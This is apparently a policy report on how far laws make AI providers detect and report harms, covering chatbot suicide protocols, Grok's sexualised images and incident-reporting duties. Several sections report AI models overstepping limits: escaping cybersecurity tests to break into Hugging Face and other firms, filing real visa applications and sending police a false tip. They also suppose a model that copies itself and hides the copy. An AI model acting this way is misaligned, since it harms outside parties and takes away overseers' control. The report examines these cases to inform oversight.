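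Surveys measure harm more directly, but they depend on people's memory and judgement. Peart and colleagues cite a poll of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of those users, 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. But 66% found chatbots beneficial and 20% said one had helped them avoid a possible crisis, which a count of harmful conversations would leave out.

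### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits companies from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and the company must publish the protocol's details. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

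From 1 July 2027, each company must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report describing the company's protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from these reports, so California should have its first figures in 2027, covering 2026.

Despite its name, the law probably reaches beyond companion apps. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that the test is what a chatbot can do, not what its maker designed it for, so the law is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots. TechNet, a technology trade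 group, objected to the bill covering such chatbots while it was before the legislature. If ChatGPT and Claude fall outside the definition, the published figures will omit most chatbot conversations.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol that includes "detection of user expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm" and a referral to crisis services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani, in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Mitrani describes the law as covering systems that hold sustained, personalised conversations simulating a human relationship. That scope gives makers of general assistants more room to argue that they are exempt than they have in California. New York does not require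 companies to report any figures, whereas the federal CSAM statute requires reports but does not require companies to search.

Other states have followed California, and by mid-2026 twelve had enacted laws on companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Like California, Oregon and Washington require companies to count referrals, but companies there must publish the count on their own websites instead of sending it to a state agency (Miller Nash, *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*).

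California passed a second law in September 2026, named after Adam Raine and supported by OpenAI. It applies mainly to chatbots that allow users under 18, and most of its duties start in July 2027. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reported that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that judges a threat credible and imminent can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

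If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the records for at least three years. The act does not require it to tell any authority, though by 2028 the attorney general must set up a way for the public to submit complaints.

### What a count of hotline messages would measure

An earlier version of SB 243 would have produced more informative figures. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), the July 2025 text required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. It also required independent audits of compliance. TechNet argued that the reporting and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. The final law drops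 the audits and replaces both counts with the number of referrals. It still requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but not to report the results.

A referral count mostly measures how readily a company's software displays a hotline message. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 suicidal users. The first recognises 900 of them and shows each the message three times, but also shows it once to 5,000 people who are not suicidal, so its company reports 7,700 referrals. The second recognises only 300, shows each the message once, and shows it to nobody else, so its company reports 300. Anyone who reads referrals as a sign of harm would think the second chatbot did far better, although it missed 700 people in danger. Anyone who reads them as a sign of care would rank the two correctly, but would also credit the first company for its 5,000 needless messages.

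The law gives companies a reason to show too many hotline messages. A user who is injured after a company fails to refer them to a hotline can sue, while an unnecessary message has almost no downside for the company. A similar incentive leads to defensive reporting, though needless reports use up police time and needless hotline messages do not.

The count also leaves out what happens after the referral message appears. OpenAI told the court in the Raine case that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. His parents allege that it also mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. A count of referrals would have included at least some of the 100. The 1,275 mentions are closer to what the July 2025 text would have counted, but the enacted law doesn't require companies to report them. Oregon goes a little further than California by also requiring companies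 to explain how clinical best practice guides their chatbots when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

The figures could still be useful. If one company's referrals halved in a year while its user numbers grew, regulators would have a reason to ask what had changed. To interpret the answer, they would need to know how many users the company has and what rule triggers a message, and SB 243 does not require companies to report user numbers.

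### Distress that users reveal gradually

A chatbot can refer only users whose distress it recognises. Peart and colleagues tested whether six models responded as well to signs of distress scattered through an ordinary conversation as they did to the same signs in a single message.

Three mental health support workers from a community service in London helped write nine scenarios, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of seriousness. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with the food in the house, and mentions five worrying things in passing. In the depression scenarios, these are poor sleep, low appetite, lack of motivation, trouble concentrating and withdrawal from other people. No single remark amounts to a crisis. Each scenario has two versions, one in which the user makes all five remarks in the 21st message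 and another in which the user makes one remark in each of messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21.

The researchers graded each model's reply to message 21 on a five-step scale, from ignoring the distress to putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers had independently decided what reply each scenario called for, and when they disagreed, the researchers used the less demanding answer. The last two columns of the table show the share of replies that at least gently suggested getting support, though the support workers usually wanted more than a gentle suggestion.

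| Model | Met the standard: signs together | Met the standard: signs spread out | Suggested support: signs together | Suggested support: signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

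All six models did worse when the user spread out the signs of distress, although the support workers' expectations barely changed. Grok 4.3 failed to acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of those conversations, compared with 1% when the signs appeared together.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. GPT-5.5 suggested support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers wanted something firmer in eight of the nine scenarios. Other practitioners might have set a different standard, since psychiatrists in an earlier study that Peart and colleagues cite agreed poorly about what makes a good reply. The researchers also tested the models with no system prompt and with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the finished products may do better. They used a Claude model to grade the replies, which could have favoured the two Claude models, but one of the researchers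 graded 80 replies without knowing which version of the conversation they came from and agreed closely with the Claude grader. These limitations don't easily explain why the same model did so much worse when the same five signs were spread out.

Human professionals can make a similar mistake. The paper cites a British government analysis of domestic killings, which found six cases where practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together.

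The laws in California and New York apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so a company could comply fully with both and still miss most of what these users revealed. Peart and colleagues suggest that developers focus on explicit crises partly because replies to explicit statements are easier to specify, test and defend in court. That would support the thesis that providers look hardest for the harms named in law. But they did not test this explanation in their experiment, and the large differences between companies under the same laws suggest that developers' own choices matter at least as much.

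### Dependence, domestic abuse and fraud

Emotional dependence is hard to count because it develops over months and overlaps with ordinary enjoyment. Peart and colleagues describe a four-week study of 981 people in which those who used a chatbot more each day reported greater loneliness, though lonely people may simply use chatbots more. A second study gives better evidence that design matters. After three weeks with a deliberately flattering chatbot, participants were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask close friends and family. The July 2025 text of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps against features that encourage more use, but the final law dropped this requirement. Adam's Law will require reasonable measures to stop chatbots encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, but neither law gives adults equivalent protection.

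A company has good reason not to report domestic abuse. An unrequested police visit can put the victim in more danger, and so can a message on a phone her partner checks. Adam's Law has an exception for a related risk, so a company need not notify a parent if doing so could seriously endanger the child. However, a company could count conversations that suggest abuse, and test how its chatbot responds to them, without reporting anyone. OpenAI did something similar for psychosis.

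Authorities exist to receive fraud reports, but they hear from victims, not from AI companies. A bank that suspects a customer of fraud generally has to file a suspicious activity report, while an AI company that sees the same person drafting the scam has no such duty. An early New York bill would have come slightly closer to imposing one. According to BillTrack50 (2025), it covered users who expressed possible physical or financial harm to others, as well as self-harm. The protocol in the enacted law covers only self-harm and suicide.

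Victims' complaints are a poor substitute for provider data. A study for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. Victims also rarely know which software the fraudster used. The AI company can see the text a fraudster generates, but not whether anybody fell for it. Mengesha and colleagues could not establish any trend for deepfake scams. They could classify fraud with cloned voices only by treating the wider population as exposed, although the relevant figure is the number of people fraudsters target.

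OpenAI looks for scams, and its threat reports describe some of the accounts it has banned. In October 2025 it estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as fraudsters used it to run them. It published the ratio without either of the underlying numbers.

Harassment is even harder to trace. Social networks can count the abusive posts they remove, but if someone uses a chatbot to write a cruel letter and emails it, the chatbot's provider has no post to remove and doesn't hear from the recipient. Anthropic reports banned accounts as a single total, which may include people who did this.

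### Grok and the Take It Down Act

Publishing intimate images of adults without their consent is a harm of this kind that platforms now have a legal duty to address. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces the removal rule.

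The Grok scandal took place before the removal duty began. In late December 2025, people on X started replying to women's photographs with requests for Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times more cautiously estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Outsiders could make these estimates because the images were posted publicly, but they could not sample what people made privately in the Grok app.

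On 9 January 2026, X limited these image requests to paying subscribers. By 14 January, Ofcom had opened an investigation and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. X then announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and would block users from generating such images where they were illegal. Reuters journalists who tested Grok afterwards reported that it still made sexualised images in response to most of their prompts, even when they said the person shown had not consented.

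Under pressure from regulators, governments and the public, X restricted the images Grok would make. It did so four months before the removal duty in the American Take It Down Act applied to it. The Act covers what people publish and what platforms leave online, not what a chatbot generates. It would also have missed many of the images, because it covers nudity and sexual acts but not a fake picture of a woman in a bikini. A standalone chatbot that does not host users' content probably falls outside the removal duty. Britain went further in February 2026, when it became an offence there to create intimate images of adults without their consent.

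The Act requires platforms to look for identical copies of an image only after a victim has found it and asked for its removal. Hash matching makes this search easy, as it does for child abuse images, but someone whose picture circulates in a private group may never know to ask. American law now requires the removal of these images, but it does not require anyone to count them, and platforms do not have to publish how many requests they receive, how many they reject or how often they miss the deadline.

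## What must developers report about dangerous behaviour by AI systems?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California already had a law on reporting AI safety incidents, but the state said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

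California's definition of an incident, which New York has copied, mostly requires that somebody has already died or been injured. A developer that discovers it has lost control of a model may therefore have no duty to tell any American authority. European rules are broader and can cover a serious cyberattack that injures nobody.

### The duties in California, New York and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. These developers must report any "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of four events:

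- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

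A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

These thresholds produce some odd results. If thieves stole a frontier model's weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. If a model carried out a cyberattack on its own, causing $900 million of damage but no injuries, the developer would probably not have to report that either. But it would have to report a loss of control that injured one person. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that only the deception clause can apply before any harm occurs.

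New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to $1 billion of damage, but lawmakers replaced it with California's definition. They kept a much shorter deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The difference may be smaller in practice, because California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that investigated for three weeks before reaching that conclusion could arguably still meet New York's deadline.

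The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that expressly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

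| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Developers of similar models that they develop, deploy or operate in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; realised catastrophe; some deception | California's definition | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
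| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2–15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, only for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
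| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

Article 73 of the AI Act separately sets reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Few other governments have anything similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found 27 provisions that impose or recommend incident reporting and recorded 78 instances where a search found none.

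### Would the laws have covered the 2026 break-ins?

KQED explains that OpenAI had told its models to hack, but only within the test. The models got past the company's internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of at least three companies during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

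Public accounts of these cases mention no deaths or injuries and no damage near $1 billion, so whether California law requires a report depends on the deception clause. OpenAI's models did subvert its controls, but a model that escapes through a technical weakness has not necessarily deceived anybody. OpenAI could also argue that the escape happened within an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. That argument is weaker, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI's own staff. Even if the models had deceived OpenAI, the incident would have to show "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the law does not specify how large an increase is material.

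The Claude cases are easier to exclude because Anthropic found no concealment. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases did not trigger the law. Google's case probably wouldn't either, unless its model deceived the company. If a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, California only encourages its developer to report, and companies rarely publish how many operations they used.

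The code of practice gives a different answer for the three companies that signed it. A break-in is a cyberattack, so each company probably had to report to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. For OpenAI, those five days would have started only after Hugging Face had dealt with the attack. But the breach has to be "serious", which is a matter of judgement. Under the Act itself, an incident must involve one of the listed harms, and the Act does not mention cyberattacks. A company could therefore argue that the code goes further than the law. It could also argue that the Act does not yet apply to a model it has not released in Europe.

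| Developer | California (and New York, had its law been in force) | EU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No report required, according to the state | Probably to the AI Office within five days |
| Anthropic | No report required, per Constantin | Probably to the AI Office within five days |
| Meta | No report required, per Constantin | Uncertain; "without undue delay" if the break-in caused a listed harm |
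| Google | Probably no report | Probably to the AI Office within five days |

SB 53 was meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policies, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly anonymised report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the state reads the definition of such an incident the same way each time, its first report could list none for a year in which models from four leading developers broke into other organisations' systems. State officials must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law does not require them to reconsider the definition of an incident.

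Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law.

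### What other disclosure laws leave out

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a September Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), found no federal law that generally requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour before it causes concrete harm. Several older laws apply in particular circumstances. For example, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Anthropic did not file publicly for a stock-market listing until October, and a brief break-in at another firm would rarely be material to a company as large as Meta or Google.

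Every US state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. If an AI model breaks into a company's systems, that duty may fall on the company whose systems it entered. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a developer that misleads consumers about safety, but that power does not require developers to report incidents.

This leaves a gap for alarming behaviour that a company finds in testing. Suppose a model under test copies itself to another server and hides the copy, and engineers find and delete the copy an hour later. No customer loses data, no investor loses money and nobody is hurt. If the company had designed the test to see whether the model would do this, even California's deception clause would not apply. Yet the result could be better evidence about future danger than many incidents that companies must report.

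### Models that never leave the company

A developer can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it, for example to write code or run experiments. SB 53 covers such models. The incident form must include a question about whether internal use was involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state keeps these summaries confidential.

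The framework requirement probably does more to make companies look for dangerous behaviour than the duty to report incidents does. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. The state can fine a developer for not following its framework, but the developer writes the framework and can commit to very little in it.

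Anthropic has a voluntary risk policy and a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and other rules (Anthropic, 2026). Both cover chemical and biological weapons and AI systems that work against their developers. The compliance framework also covers harmful manipulation, one of the four risks named in the EU's code. The voluntary policy has no threshold for it. This is some evidence that companies formally assess the risks listed in law. However, Anthropic first published its voluntary policy in 2023, before either set of duties applied, so the law seems to have added to an existing list. The documents do not show how much effort Anthropic puts into each risk.

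### The federal bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in June, would cover most of what the Reuters explainer found missing. Once developers knew or reasonably believed that a model had tried to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems, they would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department, whether or not anyone had been hurt. They would also have to report some dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help people build biological weapons, even if nobody had used them. Commerce would choose which models to cover and could impose fines of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

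The bill would probably have covered the OpenAI break-in. It exempts behaviour that a company elicits "solely" through an evaluation designed for that purpose, if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act once deployed. OpenAI set out to elicit hacking, but not an attack on Hugging Face.

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines incidents much as California does, but includes loss of control and theft of model weights even when no one is killed or injured. Developers would report to a new under secretary of commerce, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The act would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The summary names the laws of California and New York and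 a similar one in Illinois. A critic writing in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that this ban could survive even if a court struck down the federal duties, in which case neither the states nor the federal government would require reports.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

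The executive branch has moved faster, although without a binding rule. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Days later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The visa applications appear to fit that definition, but they fall well short of California's.

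The guidance could still become legally binding in California. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with federal guidance in place of its own incident rules, if the guidance is at least substantially equivalent to them. A developer that chose this route and then failed to follow the guidance would break state law.

### Learning from near misses

The federal guidance also covers near misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Aviation shows why they are worth collecting. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood a landing approach near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Weeks later, a TWA crew on the same approach descended too early and crashed into the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

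The US government responded by setting up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others describe errors and close calls, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases such as crimes and accidents. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the regulator learns of it another way. International aviation rules similarly require no-blame investigations of near misses, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

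AI developers are in a position like United's because each sees mainly its own models' failures. A shared record could show that several companies' test environments have the same weakness. Hoefer adds that it would help the government distinguish new kinds of failure from those that ordinary cybersecurity already handles. GovAI, a think tank whose work he cites, recommends extending reporting duties to near misses.

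Moran's bill would require developers to report a serious near miss if luck or an outsider prevented the harm, but not if their own safeguards did. This would keep the number of reports down, but it would also leave out cases that show which safeguards work and could be copied by other developers.

The comparison with aviation has limits. NASA can easily hide who sent a report because it receives reports from many thousands of people. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a detailed report could reveal its source. A near miss is also harder to define for software that may try thousands of forbidden actions during training. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, officials had still not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. A vague definition combined with heavy fines could lead companies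 to report defensively, as banks have.

### Does a duty to report discourage looking?

In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Hoefer reports that Anthropic did not detect this until late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay. Under a law like California's, even if it covered such an event, the reporting deadline would have started only when Anthropic detected the tip in September, and it would never have started for a company that did not check its test records.

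Suppose thorough monitoring of internal tests would uncover ten near misses a year, and each report costs the developer $300,000 in staff time, legal risk and bad publicity. A duty to report near misses would add $3 million a year to the cost of monitoring, which a company could avoid by not looking. If the reports were confidential and nobody could use them in court, the cost might fall to $20,000 each, and the duty would add only $200,000 a year. These figures are invented, but they show why aviation protects the people who report.

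Legal risk is probably the largest part of that cost. Hoefer observes that a candid report describes what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know. Moran's bill would keep the reports out of lawsuits and bar governments from using them to regulate or punish the developer, though people could still sue using evidence they obtained independently. This protection might encourage candour, but it would also prevent a regulator that learned of repeated failures from acting on the reports, except to deal with a danger to the public or national security.

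Another option, which one proponent suggests in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, is to require reports of deaths and other grave events but keep reports of near misses voluntary. This would limit how much companies are penalised for looking for problems, but those with the most embarrassing near misses would have the least reason to report them.

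So far there is little sign that developers have stopped looking for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic found and disclosed the visa applications and the false tip when no American law clearly required it to. But those disclosures brought criticism from the police and new demands from the White House, and a company that had not searched would probably have avoided both. Changing who may read a report does not remove this advantage of not searching. Requiring developers to monitor their tests and record what their models do would reduce it more directly, and the federal guidance already recommends tamper-resistant logs. Investigators could use such logs to establish when a company could have noticed an escape, even if the victim noticed first, as Hugging Face did.

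## What do providers watch for when no law requires it?

Anthropic has a team that investigates people who use Claude to study dangerous viruses, break into computers or spread propaganda. American law does not generally require the company to report such users and provides no tipline for doing so. Even so, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from seven areas of harm: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of its models. OpenAI has published similar case studies for more than two years.

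This work is the strongest evidence against the thesis that reporting mandates determine what providers look for. The published statistics fit the thesis much better, because companies count child safety reports carefully and publish few totals for anything else.

### Biology, cyberattacks and propaganda

Monitoring for biological weapons grew out of the companies' own safety frameworks, which specify which abilities mean a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's and before any law required one. Both companies now run classifiers on conversations with their more capable models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it used one automated monitor to spot biological topics and another to judge whether the answer was dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, each set up to detect one type of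 violation, and several can check the same conversation at once, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

In May 2026 one of these classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can help vaccine developers, but this project was to take place at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange, Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. It banned the accounts and told governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days and later routed biology questions to more permissive models.

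The biology classifier is meant only to stop novices from making known weapons. It let through most of the work of two researchers who were redesigning toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. Anthropic banned them for using Claude from unsupported countries. The classifier's coverage is also limited because some customers have agreements under which their conversations are not retained, and the covert platform used such a service to hide its users' requests. Although no reporting mandate required it, Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

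The sample for cyberattacks is larger. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analysed 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. About two thirds had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, while 54 had used it to move through a network after breaking in. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques was a poor indicator of skill. Anthropic found that a better warning sign was the use of software that lets the model carry out successive stages of an attack by itself.

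In its study, Anthropic rated 33% of accounts medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six. The increase may not hold for attackers in general, because Anthropic picked the accounts it knew most about. It also scored them with its own system, and better investigations could also have raised the scores. The findings affected what the company looks for by informing its safeguards against malware and mass data theft.

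OpenAI's recent case studies concentrate on propaganda and fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that led from AI-generated social media posts to a supposed Israeli think tank, which published a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian campaign had recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of the material the campaign published was the researchers' own work, so a search for AI-written propaganda would have missed it. Some investigations begin with a tip instead of a classifier, such as the one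 in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), where WhatsApp supplied the lead.

### Why companies do this work

Anthropic justifies watching biology mainly by the scale of the possible harm. It tightened its safeguards once it could no longer be sure that its models were too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The scale of harm explains the biology classifiers well but the work on propaganda poorly, since OpenAI itself says the campaign behind the false think tank seems to have reached fairly small audiences.

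Government interest probably explains more of the work on propaganda. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) that it shares its findings partly to support efforts by the US and its allies. The operations it exposed between June and October 2026 came from Russia, Iran and China. Governments may therefore influence what a company looks for without passing a law. The case studies can't show how strong that influence is, because OpenAI chooses which ones to publish.

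Some of the monitoring also protects the companies' own business. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covers a group of accounts that blamed AI data centres for rising household electricity bills. Anthropic's work against distillation protects its business more clearly. Since February it has identified distillation campaigns by seven Chinese developers, including one by Alibaba that it says involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic gives the number of exchanges for five of the seven developers but not the number for biological misuse. Commercial interest, like a legal duty, can therefore lead a company to produce detailed figures.

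The effect of fear of lawsuits is harder to trace. A company could expect to be sued if its model helped someone make a weapon, which is a reason to monitor for such misuse. But monitoring also creates evidence that can be used against the company, and British Columbia's case against OpenAI relies on what OpenAI's own reviewers found. Concern for reputation also creates mixed incentives, since publishing a case study makes a company seem vigilant but shows that criminals found its model useful. Anthropic wrote in September that it knew of no other private company that had published evidence of its platform's potential misuse for biological weapons. If publishing such cases clearly improved a company's reputation, more companies would presumably have done it.

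A company can usually stop voluntary monitoring whenever it likes, whatever its reason for starting. In early 2025, Meta began to allow more derogatory language about immigrants and trans people and ended its American fact-checking programmes, as Tech Policy Press describes. Meta's changes applied to social media, but an AI provider could drop its propaganda investigations just as freely. Biological monitoring has become harder to drop because California can now fine large developers for departing from their own published safety frameworks.

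### What the transparency pages count

The table compares the two companies' transparency pages and related publications. Figures are for January to June 2026 unless the table gives another period.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 11.4 million, with no reasons given | No total |
| Appeals against bans | 398,000, of which 42,000 succeeded | No total |
| Child safety reports | 15,079, in three categories | 126,597, in one total |
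| Government requests for user data | In separate half-yearly reports | 794, including 28 emergency requests |
| Biology, cyberattacks, propaganda | Case studies; study of 832 accounts | Case studies |
| Moderation by type of harm, EU only | Some features of Claude.ai, May–December 2025 | ChatGPT and four other services, 2025 |

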